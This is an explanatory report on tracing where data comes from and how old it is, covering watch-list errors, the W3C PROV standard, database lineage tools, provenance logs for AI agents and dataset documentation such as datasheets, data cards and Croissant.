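In February 2026, the judge barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer had probable cause to think the person was likely to escape. The government must also report on such arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government appealed in April. Public Citizen, which helps represent the plaintiffs, says ICE later appealed a ruling that let them also sue on behalf of others. The February order does not require ICE to correct or test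 ELITE's data, but the reports could give some indication of the data's accuracy if officers included the score that led to each arrest.

### Notice, access, correction and deletion

Alsup wrote that bad information in the central database can spread "like a bad credit report that will never go away". Credit reports are subject to stricter rules. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that rejects an applicant because of a credit report must tell the applicant, who can see the file and dispute it. Credit bureaus must correct or delete information they cannot verify, and most negative entries disappear after seven years. After a deletion, the person can have the bureau notify certain recent recipients of the report.

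People on a watch list receive no formal notice and may find out only when an airline refuses to let them board. Judge Alsup accepted this, reasoning that warning everyone on the list would help real terrorists. He held that remedies could wait until the government took some concrete action against the person.

His argument is strong for watch lists but doesn't apply to citizenship files. Telling a woman that her Social Security file lists her as a non-citizen reveals no secret, and she may have a naturalisation certificate that proves she is a citizen. The government could notify her before it sends her name to a state election office.

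People may not get access to their records even after they complain. Ibrahim filed a request in March 2005 and a year later received a letter saying that officials had modified her records where they decided a correction was warranted. The letter did not say whether there had been an error or whether anyone had corrected the copies, and Alsup ruled that it was inadequate.

DHS later replaced that procedure with one called TRIP. *Opinion and Order* (2014), a ruling in a separate case, describes a group of citizens and permanent residents, including four military veterans, who could not board their flights. They had all applied to TRIP but still had to go to court.

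Another weakness of TRIP is that its staff review complaints using existing records. They may contact the agency that nominated the person, but they do no new fieldwork. In Ibrahim's case, the mistake began on the agent's form, so the form would have matched the no-fly list, and someone had to ask the agent what he had meant to find the error.

The people recorded in citizenship files are mainly the ones who have to get errors corrected. The 2006 auditors expected that people with discrepancies might have to correct their records with Social Security or DHS. A voter who shows her certificate to the county can stay on the roll, but the next check could flag her again unless somebody also updates her Social Security file.

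Deletion after a set period is the weakest of the four remedies for watch lists. The State Department keeps the files that explain a visa revocation until the person is 90 and has not applied for a visa in the past ten years. Yet when the government tried to keep details of the watch lists out of Alsup's ruling, he cited a law that ordinarily treats such security information as too stale to protect after three years.

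Automatic deletion could remove someone who is still dangerous, so a better rule would be for an entry to expire unless an agent renews it and gives a reason. Under a one-year limit, the agent who nominated Ibrahim would have had to review the nomination in November 2005, while she was still in the central database, and he might have noticed his mistake with the boxes.

ELITE can harm people other than the person it has on record. If a man moved out three years ago and his old address still has a high score, officers will go to the home of whoever lives there now. Those residents have no file to see or correct, and only checking who lives there before the visit would protect them.

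## The W3C PROV standard and how a trace is computed

To carry out Judge Alsup's order, officials had to identify which entries in ten government databases and lists came from one FBI form. Software could do much of that work if every database recorded its sources in the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published such a format, PROV, on 30 April 2013. It consists of twelve documents, four of which are W3C Recommendations, according to Dublin Core. The central document, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), sets out the data model using a notation that people can read.

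### Entities, activities and agents

PROV describes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a building or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of running software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. When the clerk typed building B into the city's register, the entry was an entity, the typing was an activity and the clerk was an agent.

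Relations connect these things. An audit mostly needs five of them.

| Relation | Meaning | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | The activity began to use the entity | The ranking run read the occupancy estimate |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity finished producing the entity | The visit produced the inspector's report |
| wasDerivedFrom(new entity, old entity) | The old entity affected the new one | The estimate came from the register entry |
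| wasAttributedTo(entity, agent) | The agent bears responsibility for the entity | The inspector wrote the report |
| wasInvalidatedBy(entity, activity) | The activity ended the entity or made it expire | A correction replaced the register entry |

Derivation is the hardest of these to record. Moreau and Missier point out that an artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. Painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. Software that records only a process's inputs and outputs therefore can't reliably determine which input affected which output. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides which outputs derive from which inputs.

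### The flood ranking as a graph

Suppose the fire department still uses the old register for its schedule of inspections, and that the city also used the January occupancy estimate in a plan for emergency shelters. In PROV notation, the main facts about building B look like this:

```
activity(visit, 2014-03-12T10:00:00, 2014-03-12T10:40:00,
         [prov:type="observation"])
activity(measuring, 2026-06-01T07:50:00, 2026-06-01T07:50:00,
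         [prov:type="observation"])

wasGeneratedBy(report, visit)
wasAttributedTo(report, inspector)
wasGeneratedBy(gauge_reading, measuring)

wasDerivedFrom(old_entry, report)
wasDerivedFrom(new_entry, old_entry)
wasDerivedFrom(estimate, new_entry)
wasDerivedFrom(ranking, estimate)
wasDerivedFrom(ranking, gauge_reading)
wasDerivedFrom(fire_schedule, old_entry)
wasDerivedFrom(shelter_plan, estimate)
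```

These lines form a graph, with a point for each thing and an arrow for each relation. A programmer could build the same graph with prov, a Python library that implements the model.

To trace the ranking backward, an auditor finds every line in which it is the newer entity, notes the older one, and repeats the search for each result:

1. The ranking came from the estimate and the gauge reading.
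2. The estimate came from the new entry. The gauge reading has no earlier source.
3. The new entry came from the old entry.
4. The old entry came from the report, which has no earlier source.

The trace ends at two observations, the gauge reading from 07:50 that morning and the inspector's observation from 12 March 2014. The oldest observation behind the ranking is therefore 12.2 years old.

For the forward trace, the auditor looks for lines in which the wrong record is the older entity. The old entry leads to the new entry and the fire schedule. The new entry leads to the estimate, which leads to the ranking and the shelter plan. The city has to correct both register entries and then recompute all four results, with the estimate before the ranking and the shelter plan. Some of the results may not change.

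An auditor who traced forward from the new entry, where the firefighter's report had exposed the problem, would never reach the fire schedule. It is safer to trace back to the earliest record that contains the error and go forward from there. If the owner converted B in 2019, the earliest such record is the old entry, because the inspector's report accurately describes what he saw in 2014. If the inspector went to the wrong building, the trace has to start from his report.

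Marking the new entry with wasInvalidatedBy would record when the city withdrew it but would not change the four results. Somebody would still have to run the forward trace and tell the people who use those results. The DIA failed to do this in 2002 after it declared an Iraqi defector a fabricator.

### What a valid record can leave out

Nearly all times in PROV are optional, so a record can follow the standard without any observation date. The time in wasGeneratedBy is when an entity was complete, which for the new entry is May 2023. The graph above therefore gives the visit its own start and end times.

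A missing link is more dangerous than a missing date because it can make a copy look like an origin. If the 2023 copying had left no derivation line, carelessly written software would have treated the new entry as the original source. The label "observation", which the city added itself, prevents this because any end point without it counts as having an unknown age.

PROV can also record who wrote a set of statements and when, because a named set of PROV statements, called a bundle, is itself an entity. If a contractor reconstructed the links between the two registers in 2025, an auditor could see from the bundle's date that the links were not recorded when the copying happened.

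### Setting a staleness flag

The city needs to decide when an observation is too old. Suppose facts of a certain kind change at a steady rate *r* a year, so that the same fraction of the correct entries goes wrong in every short period. The chance that an entry still holds *t* years after the observation is then

P(t) = e^(−rt)

If buildings change use at a rate *r* of 3% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that B's 12.2-year-old entry is still correct is e^(−0.03 × 12.2), or about 69%. To keep the chance of an error below *w*, the city needs a new observation within −ln(1 − *w*)/*r* years. For a 5% limit, that is 0.0513/0.03, or about 1.7 years. The city's earlier five-year limit would let the chance of an error reach 14%. Five years would meet the 5% target only if no more than about 1% of buildings changed use each year.

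The 5% here is the chance that an entry almost due for a visit is wrong. If inspectors spread their visits evenly, about 2.5% of the whole register would be wrong at any time. A city that could accept 5% across the register could wait about three and a half years between visits, which would halve the work.

Inspectors could estimate the rate by revisiting 200 randomly chosen buildings whose entries are all five years old. If 28 entries were wrong, the estimate would be −ln(172/200)/5, or about 3% a year. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%.

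The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The entry was right on the day of the observation. If inspectors make mistakes in 3% of visits, the chance for B falls from 69% to 67%.
- The rate stays the same. A new planning law could lead hundreds of owners to convert their warehouses in one year.
- All the entries change at the same rate. If some buildings change at 1% a year and others at 5%, the chances after 12.2 years are 89% and 54%, so one limit for both is too strict for the first group and too lax for the second.
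- Changes don't reverse. A building that became flats and then a warehouse again would match its old entry.

The second and third assumptions are the most likely to fail. The rate at which an entry goes out of date can depend on what it contains. In citizenship files, for example, "non-citizen" goes out of date far more often than "citizen". Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the register lists a warehouse as flats, a crew goes to an empty building, but if it lists flats as a warehouse, people are left in a flood. The city should therefore set a shorter limit for buildings it records as empty or nearly empty.

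With limits in place, software can set the flag in four steps:

1. Trace the recommendation back to all its end points.
2. Find the observation date at each, and flag any end point that has none as "age unknown".
3. Compare each observation's age with the limit for that kind of fact.
4. If it is over the limit, show the flag and the date beside the recommendation.

With a one-hour limit for river gauges, the reading passes and the entry for B fails.

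The flag belongs beside B's line in the ranking. If the ranking covers 100 buildings and each entry independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is below 1%. A single flag on the whole list would therefore almost always be on. It would resemble the general warnings that US commanders reportedly received about old data on Iranian targets. To flag individual buildings, the city has to know which register row led to each line of the ranking.

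### Table, column and row

Lineage varies in its level of detail. Table-level lineage shows that the occupancy table came from the building register. Column-level lineage shows that the number of people came from the register's column for a building's use, which helps when the city wants to change the codes in that column. Row-level lineage shows that B's estimate came from B's row. Because each row has its own observation date, only row-level lineage can connect B's place in the ranking to the visit in March 2014.

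Large organisations often track lineage only to the level of whole tables. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes Meta's lineage system, which follows data across graphs with billions of points but deliberately records nothing below the dataset level. This is enough to find every team that uses a faulty table.

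### Why, where and how

Database researchers have defined more precisely what it means for a row to contribute to a result. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished why-provenance from where-provenance in *Why and Where* (2001). *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys both, along with how-provenance.

Suppose the city replaces its occupancy model with a simple lookup that uses two tables. One lists buildings, combining the building register with the tax office's list. The other lists typical numbers of people.

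| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | buildings | B, warehouse (from the building register) |
| b2 | buildings | B, warehouse (from the tax list) |
| t1 | typical | warehouse, 4 people |
| t2 | typical | flats, 60 people |

This query finds the typical number for each building:

```
SELECT DISTINCT buildings.name, typical.people
FROM buildings JOIN typical ON buildings.kind = typical.kind
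```

The answer is one row, (B, 4). Its provenance depends on the question:

- Where-provenance gives the place a value was copied from. The number 4 came from row t1.
- Why-provenance gives the sets of rows that are enough to produce the answer. These are {b1, t1} and {b2, t1}.
- How-provenance also gives the way the rows combine. It is the expression b1·t1 + b2·t1, in which multiplication joins rows that the query used together and addition separates alternatives.

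Where-provenance would mislead an auditor here. Row t1 is correct, since a typical warehouse may well hold four people. The mistake is the word "warehouse" in the buildings table, and the query used that word only to choose a row. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026), an article about a widely used query engine, warns that columns used for matching, filtering or grouping can affect a result without appearing in it, so column-level lineage has to include them too.

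The how-provenance expression is useful because an auditor can replace its row labels with other values. The two operations can also be interpreted in different ways, as *Query By Provenance* (2016) explains. To test the answer without the building register, the auditor sets b1 to 0 and the other rows to 1. The result is 1, so the answer still stands because of the tax list.

Replacing multiplication with "the earlier date" and addition with "the later date" gives the answer's age. If the observations behind b1, b2 and t1 date from 2014, 2021 and 2025, the first alternative dates from 2014 and the second from 2021, so the answer dates from 2021, the later of the two.

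Now suppose the tax office had copied its entry from the building register. Row b2 is then a copy of b1, so the expression becomes b1·t1 + b1·t1, or 2·b1·t1. This means one source was used twice, and the date reverts to 2014. The calculation works only if somebody recorded the copying. Nobody could do it for the reports on Iraq's mobile factories, where one informant looked like several.

The theory handles missing data poorly. According to *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019), the algebraic approach has largely been confined to queries without negation. Many safety checks involve negation because they test whether something is absent. In 1999, planners in effect asked whether the target in Belgrade matched anything on the no-strike list. The answer was "no" because the list had no row for the embassy's new address, so a trace would have nothing to find. An auditor of such a check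 has to ask how complete the list was and when somebody last updated it.

### Capturing lineage automatically

Writing PROV statements by hand for millions of rows is impractical. OpenLineage is an open standard for software that reports its own lineage. Its *Object Model* has three main parts: a dataset, which for a database should be a table; a job, such as a script that calculates occupancy; and a run, which is one execution of the job. When a run starts or finishes, the software sends a message with the time, the job, and the datasets it read and wrote. A central server joins these messages into a graph. Optional extensions called facets add details such as a query's text or a dataset's version.

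For column-level lineage, the software can read the plan that a data-processing engine makes before it runs a query. In the lookup above, OpenLineage would class the column of typical numbers as a direct source and the two columns used for matching as indirect sources. It records the columns used in a join or filter as indirect sources for every output column, because the join or filter affects all of them.

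Other tools use only the text of the query. Zhang, Miao and Wang (2025) argue in *LINEAGEX* that existing column-level systems either slow queries down or are not accurate enough, and they offer a small library that reads the SQL code instead. Because the code does not contain the data, this method can't show which row affected the result.

Automatic records can contain too many links. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. Software that linked every input to every output would record four links, two of them false. The facet lets a job list the true sources of each output. OpenLineage also allows column-level detail for one output and table-level links for another in the same record.

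They can also contain too few. Apache Airflow is a program that schedules data jobs and can report their lineage. Apache Airflow's *Troubleshooting* page lists several gaps:

- Tasks that run ordinary Python code or a self-contained software package are a "black box", and their inputs and outputs may be missing.
- Tasks that start a job on another system often learn only whether it succeeded.
- The program may stop collecting lineage for a complex task after ten seconds.

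In the first two cases, the server still receives a message that the task ran. If the city's occupancy model ran this way, the graph would show a successful run on 3 January but might show no link to the building register. Before relying on a forward trace, an auditor should compare the list of jobs with the list of those that reported their inputs.

### What row-level lineage costs

The main argument against row-level lineage used to be the storage it required. In *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025) tested TensProv, a method that needs less storage. For each step, it keeps a grid with a one wherever an output row came from an input row and zeros elsewhere, and stores only the ones. To follow a row through several steps, the software looks it up in each step's grid in turn. They compared TensProv with an earlier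 method that records the history of every value.

| Dataset | Rows | Steps | TensProv | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 | 0.36 MB | 187 MB |
| Compas (reoffending) | 7,214 | 7 | 3.52 MB | 219 MB |
| Census (income) | 32,561 | 5 | 10.44 MB | 4,012 MB |

For the census data, that is about 320 bytes a row instead of about 123,000. Recording took less than two seconds for each dataset, and queries took milliseconds. In a separate test, TensProv needed under 15 MB to record a join of two tables with about 2.5 million rows each, a join the earlier method could not process.

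With overhead that low, a city could easily keep row-level lineage for its buildings. But Belhajjame and colleagues designed TensProv for developers who are still building a pipeline. It keeps its records in memory, whereas an auditor who arrives months later needs them on disk.

Linking rows also isn't enough to trace some steps. If software fills in a missing value with the column's average, every row with a value in that column contributed to it, but TensProv's grid links the new row only to its old version. TensProv keeps a copy of the whole input table for such steps, because an auditor couldn't tell from the grid alone where the average came from.

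### Records for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can plan a task and use tools, such as a search engine or a database. It decides what to read as it goes, so nobody can draw its lineage graph in advance.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It represents the AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, each tool use and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. A programmer adds one line of code to each tool and wraps the model in a small piece of software that records the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. The same graph then contains both the agent's steps and the ordinary data processing, so an auditor can trace through both.

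They demonstrated it on a planned system for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. A backward trace can find the prompt behind a bad decision, and a forward trace can find the later layers it influenced. The live link from the printer's sensors was still under development. The evaluation showed that such traces were possible but did not measure how often they were complete.

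Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* is a more detailed form for each piece of data an agent reads. It has fields for the source, the type of processing, the decision the data served, how long to keep the record, and a hash, which is a kind of digital fingerprint. Its only timestamp is for when the agent read the data, so if an agent looked up building B on 1 June 2026, the record would carry that date and have no field for the observation date. The page lists links between successive records as "planned", so software could not yet follow a chain of them automatically.

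Even a complete graph shows only what influenced a decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. If an agent reads both the 2014 entry and the firefighter's report and still ranks B near the bottom, both documents appear in its trace, even though one contradicts that ranking. The paper reviews 71 works and finds no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to decision. It also finds that few works report records that reveal tampering.

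### How hashes and signatures protect a log

A provenance record is of little use in a dispute if the organisation under investigation could have rewritten it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. If each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry breaks every later link. The organisation could still rebuild the chain after altering an entry, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent hash.

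Large logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. The operator can then show that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes. A digital signature shows which key signed the log, and an outside service can certify the time. A dishonest operator might show different versions of the log to different people. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each new version before anyone accepts it.

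*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines most of these methods to seal records of AI agents' work. In tests, altering a field, removing the seal or changing the timestamp made verification fail. The records averaged 76 KB per run. Recording slowed the agents by 3.2% on average, but the uncertainty ranged from 10.5% faster to 16.9% slower, so the true slowdown could be close to zero. Tracing forward five steps through a graph with 10 million links took under 50 milliseconds in nearly all cases.

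Completeness was a bigger problem. Each of the ten test scenarios had a list of the kinds of evidence a full record should contain, and the records contained on average 65% of the kinds listed. The system captured every expected model call and every expected call through its standard tool interface, but it could not yet capture some other events, such as commands run outside the agent's own process. The 65% figure comes from the system's own developer, who used one small language model on one machine, and it could be higher or lower elsewhere.

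In an earlier version, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, and no error message appeared. In a later test, a server with an incorrectly prepared database returned a success code for 41,774 uploads but wrote no rows. A signature can't reveal such a loss, because it is valid even when the record is incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the empty records only by comparing them with a list of what should have been there, and an organisation that keeps such logs needs the same kind of list.

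The holder of the signing key can also sign a false record, and no later check of the seal will detect that it is false. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a newer design in which the service that an agent contacts signs a receipt for each request. In the city's case, the building register would sign what it sent to the ranking system, so neither side could later change its account on its own. The receipt for B would be good evidence that the register listed B as a warehouse on 1 June 2026, but the evidence that B actually was one would still be the inspector's visit in 2014.

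## Datasheets, data cards and provenance labels for datasets

An auditor could trace building B back to 2014 because the city had recorded how each entry came from the one before. An organisation that gets a dataset from someone else often has no such record and at best receives a document about the dataset as a whole, such as a datasheet, a data card or a provenance label. These documents mainly help people choose data, especially for training AI models, so they contain little about any single row.

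### Datasheets and data cards

Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that dataset creators publish datasheets, as manufacturers of electronic components do. The creators answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They explain, for example, who made the dataset and on whose behalf, how and when they collected the data, whether it covers every possible case or only a sample, and whether it depends on other datasets. Fox, Gajderowicz and Lyu reprint the questions in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024).

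Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer them as the work proceeds. This is especially useful for dates, because an inspector knows the date of a visit on the day, but a clerk who writes the datasheet nine years later may have only file timestamps. They demonstrated datasheets on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews. They chose these because the creators had documented them so well that many answers were easy to find, and answers for an old building register would be much harder to find.

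The datasheet questions are not meant as a checklist, and dataset creators should omit any that don't apply. But a reader then can't always tell whether a missing answer means "not applicable" or "nobody knows", so writing "unknown" in the second case would be more useful than leaving the answer out.

Google's version is the data card, which Pushkarna and colleagues introduced in *Data Cards* (2022). The dataset's producers fill in a template that has some fixed choices. For example, they mark the dataset as safe for production, safe for research, safe only under some conditions, or restricted to approved uses. They leave the options they rejected on the card for readers to see. They also list the suitable and unsuitable uses they know about, since nobody could list them all. A clerk who described the city's register in 2014 might not have imagined that a model would use it to estimate how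 many people were in a building.

A datasheet can also explain a decision that a lineage graph only records. Darapaneni and colleagues had a cleaned heart disease table with six values that were filled in, not observed. They want the datasheet to explain why the team filled the gaps that way, why it didn't delete the incomplete rows, and what the filled cells now mean. Otherwise, the next user has to work this out from the graph.

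### The Data Provenance Standards

Companies that buy data from each other need something shorter and more uniform. In November 2023, the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, proposed eight standards for labelling datasets. Experts from 19 companies, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, had worked on them. In Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), the alliance's director said that more than 50 organisations had helped test the standards and the alliance had cut the eight to three. The three cover a dataset's source, provenance and use. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of an unofficial demonstration project, version 1.0.0 of the standards has 22 fields.

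The data supplier fills in the label. The label's main fields appear below, based on Cisco engineer Lisa Bobbitt's list in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* and the explanations in the CDP Institute's *Why data provenance standards are essential for modern marketing success* (2024).

| Field | What the supplier enters | Where, when or by whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The organisation that issues the dataset | By whom |
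| Source | The organisation that created the data, if it is not the issuer | By whom |
| Place of collection | The geographical location where someone first collected the data | Where |
| Creation date | When someone or something generated the data | When |
| Issue date | When the issuer released the dataset | When, but only for the release |
| Method | How someone collected, generated or compiled the data | None of these |
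| Storage and processing locations | Where organisations keep and process the data | Where, but only for later handling |
| Confidentiality and privacy | Types of sensitive data and any tools used to protect it | None of these |
| Licence and intended use | What users may do with the data and what it is good for | None of these |

A supplier could fill in every field on the label correctly without revealing how old any particular row is. The issue date is a kind of entry date, so a label for the city's new register would show 9 May 2023. The creation date is closer to an observation date, but it has to cover the whole dataset, so for a register that inspectors have added to for decades, it would be a range spanning decades.

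"By whom" also refers to an organisation here, not the inspector who visited the building. Naming the organisation is still useful because some companies republish other people's data as if it were their own.

### The OASIS draft

The alliance took its standards to OASIS, a technical standards body, where a committee first met in April 2025. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* set a target of late 2025 for the final version, but the committee was still working on a draft in 2026.

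OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) dates the draft 7 May 2026 and invites comments until 12 June. Hagen (2026), one of the draft's editors, wrote in *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt* that the committee would deal with the comments after that date. The alliance's version 1.0.0 is therefore a finished industry specification, while the OASIS version was still at its first public draft.

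The committee behind the draft had eight voting members when it approved the text, and six voted yes, according to Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*. All six worked for Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data. The committee's small size doesn't make the draft bad, but the label will help buyers only if many suppliers adopt it.

The committee has also argued about the basic structure. Sparrell (2025) started a thread, *Help in resolving comment on source/provenance/use on PR#20*, in which a commenter asked why source and provenance were separate. The alliance's Kristina Podnar replied that the division helps technical, legal and business users, who need the information for different reasons. She also listed earlier versions, including one made up of plain questions such as who supplied the data, when it was produced and where it was collected.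 An auditor would probably find those questions easier to use.

Garrepy explains in *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards* that version 1.0.0 labels a dataset as a whole. The OASIS charter includes plans for labels on databases, tables and columns, but it does not mention rows. It also covers data that one program requests from another, so a label could in principle accompany the answer to a query about a single building. The alliance compared its fields with the W3C's PROV and found little overlap, which is plausible because PROV links individual things to each other, while the label describes one dataset.

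Other bodies are working on similar documents. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists a draft international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC FDIS 5181, dated July 2026. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a dataset documentation template from another proposed standard, drafted in September 2025. A supplier could end up describing the same data in several formats.

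### IBM's trial

The best-known evidence for the alliance's standards comes from IBM, which helped write them. IBM staff review each dataset before the company uses it to build AI models. In 2024, IBM asked data scientists and researchers to apply the standards to several types of data, including its own and third-party data. Its privacy and ethics experts then checked whether the entries were complete and accurate.

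*How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* (Montgomery, 2024) reports that average review time fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own data over eight months.

IBM also changed its technology and other procedures during those months, and it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the standards. The number of requests was also rising fast, and if the new ones were simpler, the average would have fallen anyway. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* later described the figures as estimates and said the standards had "helped contribute" to them. The OASIS charter less carefully presents them as results of testing the standards.

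A faster review is not necessarily better. To show that its reviews had improved, IBM would need to report whether reviewers still caught as many unsuitable datasets as before. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) mentions early signs of better data quality but gives no figures.

The trial's more useful lesson is to word questions clearly. When staff had trouble with the standards, the cause was generally unclear wording or guidance, not a lack of expertise. One field required suppliers to say whether data was anonymised, which they could do accurately only if they understood several legal definitions. IBM recommended asking them instead to name the privacy tool they had used. The same approach would work for dates, since "When did someone last visit the building?" is easier to answer correctly than "Is this record up to date?"

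### How well people complete them

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets on public websites where AI developers share them. Publishers were most likely to describe what a dataset was for and why it was made. They were least likely to describe how the data was collected and processed, which they often omitted entirely.

The parts that should contain the provenance were therefore the emptiest. The study suggests that publishers concentrate on describing use and spend little effort on the early stages. Another possible reason is that the person who uploads a dataset may not have collected it. They can often work out its uses from the file, but not who gathered the data or when.

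The study measured whether information was present, which is easier than measuring whether it was true. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documents, has a similar limitation. Its indicators include whether a document mentions a way to remove records, different versions of the dataset, its withdrawal from use, or an audit. These are useful checks, especially for anyone who may need to recall bad data, but a publisher could mention a removal process that nobody follows.

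According to IBM's case study, public provenance information can be wrong or missing, and staff then have to track down the details themselves. Most users have fewer people for this than IBM, so they have to trust what the publisher says.

Publishers also have a reason to make their data look good. The OASIS charter says clear lineage information will make suppliers' datasets more valuable. If buyers can't check a label, a false one could raise the price as much as a true one. Naming a responsible legal entity helps, because a buyer then knows whom to complain to or sue. Naming one helps more when the label describes a licence, which a lawyer can look up, than when it gives the date of a visit that left no other trace.

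### What Croissant can check

Defenders of dataset documents reply that software can check much of their content if it is machine-readable. The main format for this is Croissant, which Akhtar and colleagues presented in *Croissant* (2024). It builds on Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary for describing things on the web. A Croissant file gives general information such as the dataset's name and licence, lists the data files with their columns and data types, and includes details for machine learning, such as which rows are for training and which for testing. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes an extension that covers responsible AI.

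*Croissant Baker* (2026) points out that users can treat such a file as a contract and detect changes in the data's files or columns before they train a model. Suppose the invented city's old register had a column for inspection dates, and a Croissant file listed that column. When the city moved the register in May 2023, software could have compared the new table with the file and reported the missing column. Somebody could then have restored the dates while the old system was still available.

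The column would also have passed this check if a clerk had entered "9 May 2023" in every row, because it would exist and contain valid dates. The city could catch that with its own test, such as a warning when thousands of buildings share one inspection date, but no test of the file alone could show that an inspector had gone to the wrong building.

Croissant has spread quickly. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large platforms for sharing datasets, now support it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires a file with the responsible AI extension for every dataset submitted in 2026. Such a requirement should reduce the number of empty documents, but some authors find it hard to meet. In surveys conducted after papers were accepted for the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in the datasets and benchmarks track reported trouble with submission, mainly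 with where they could host their data and with producing Croissant files.

New tools reduce that work. *Croissant Baker* describes software that produces the files for datasets whose owners can't upload them, such as medical records. The software works out their structure from the data, but includes responsible AI information only if the user supplies it. This is sensible, because a program can't work out facts such as who visited a building from the structure of the data.

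*CroissantMiner* instead uses a language model to read the paper about a dataset and fill in 30 fields. That could help with the many datasets that have a paper but no card. But if the paper gives the wrong collection dates, the card will repeat them, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

### A card for the building register

Suppose the city's planning department had written a good card for its register before anyone built the occupancy model. The card below is invented, but its questions follow those in datasheets and data cards.

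| Question | Answer on the card | What it leaves out about building B |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the register? | The planning department | Which inspector visited B |
| How and when did they collect the data? | Inspectors have visited buildings since 1995 | The visit to B was in March 2014 |
| Does it depend on other data? | The city copied it from an older register on 9 May 2023 | Whether anyone has since corrected B in the older one |
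| Did anyone clean the data? | A clerk filled in 900 missing uses, based on neighbouring buildings | Whether B was one of the 900 |
| What is it unsuitable for? | Estimating how many people are in a building | Nothing, since the warning covers every building |
| Who maintains it? | The planning department, with no schedule for new visits | When someone will next visit B |

An engineer who read this card in time would have learned that the register was a copy, that nobody revisited buildings on a schedule, and that its owners advised against the use the engineer had in mind. That would have been enough reason to find other data or to send inspectors to the buildings near the river first, which could have prevented the mistake.

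The card would be much less help to the official looking at the evacuation ranking on 1 June 2026, who could tell from it only that the entry for B might be up to 31 years old.

A more detailed card could show how old the entries are. Suppose the register covers 50,000 buildings and 3% of them change use each year, as assumed earlier. With invented average entry ages for each group, the expected errors are as follows.

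| Last visit | Buildings | Average age of entry | Expected share now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years ago | 30,000 | 2.5 years | 7% |
| 5 to 10 years ago | 12,000 | 7.5 years | 20% |
| More than 10 years ago | 5,000 | 12 years | 30% |
| No date on record | 3,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

About 13% of the dated entries would be wrong, a figure that would help someone decide whether to use the register at all. But B's entry is 12.2 years old and has a 31% chance of being wrong, more than twice the average, and the official would need B's date to know that. The city would have to keep the date of each visit in the register to compile this table, so it could also show B's date beside B's place in the ranking, which would be more useful than any card.

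In training data, by contrast, one wrong warehouse among thousands of examples would hardly matter. It matters more whether the buildings as a group were typical and how the city chose them and cleaned their records, and a card can describe all of that. Defenders of datasheets can fairly reply that this is what datasheets were meant for. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry of approved data without a datasheet, and that seems right. But a datasheet approved for training does not necessarily cover the rows that the model reads later.

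A card for training data also stays accurate for longer, because developers can keep the exact file it describes. A building register changes every week, so a card written in 2023 would miss every visit and correction since then. Software could recount the entries by age each night, but somebody in the planning department would have to revise the list of unsuitable uses each time another department connected a new system to the register.

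## Banks and the BCBS 239 rules on tracing risk data

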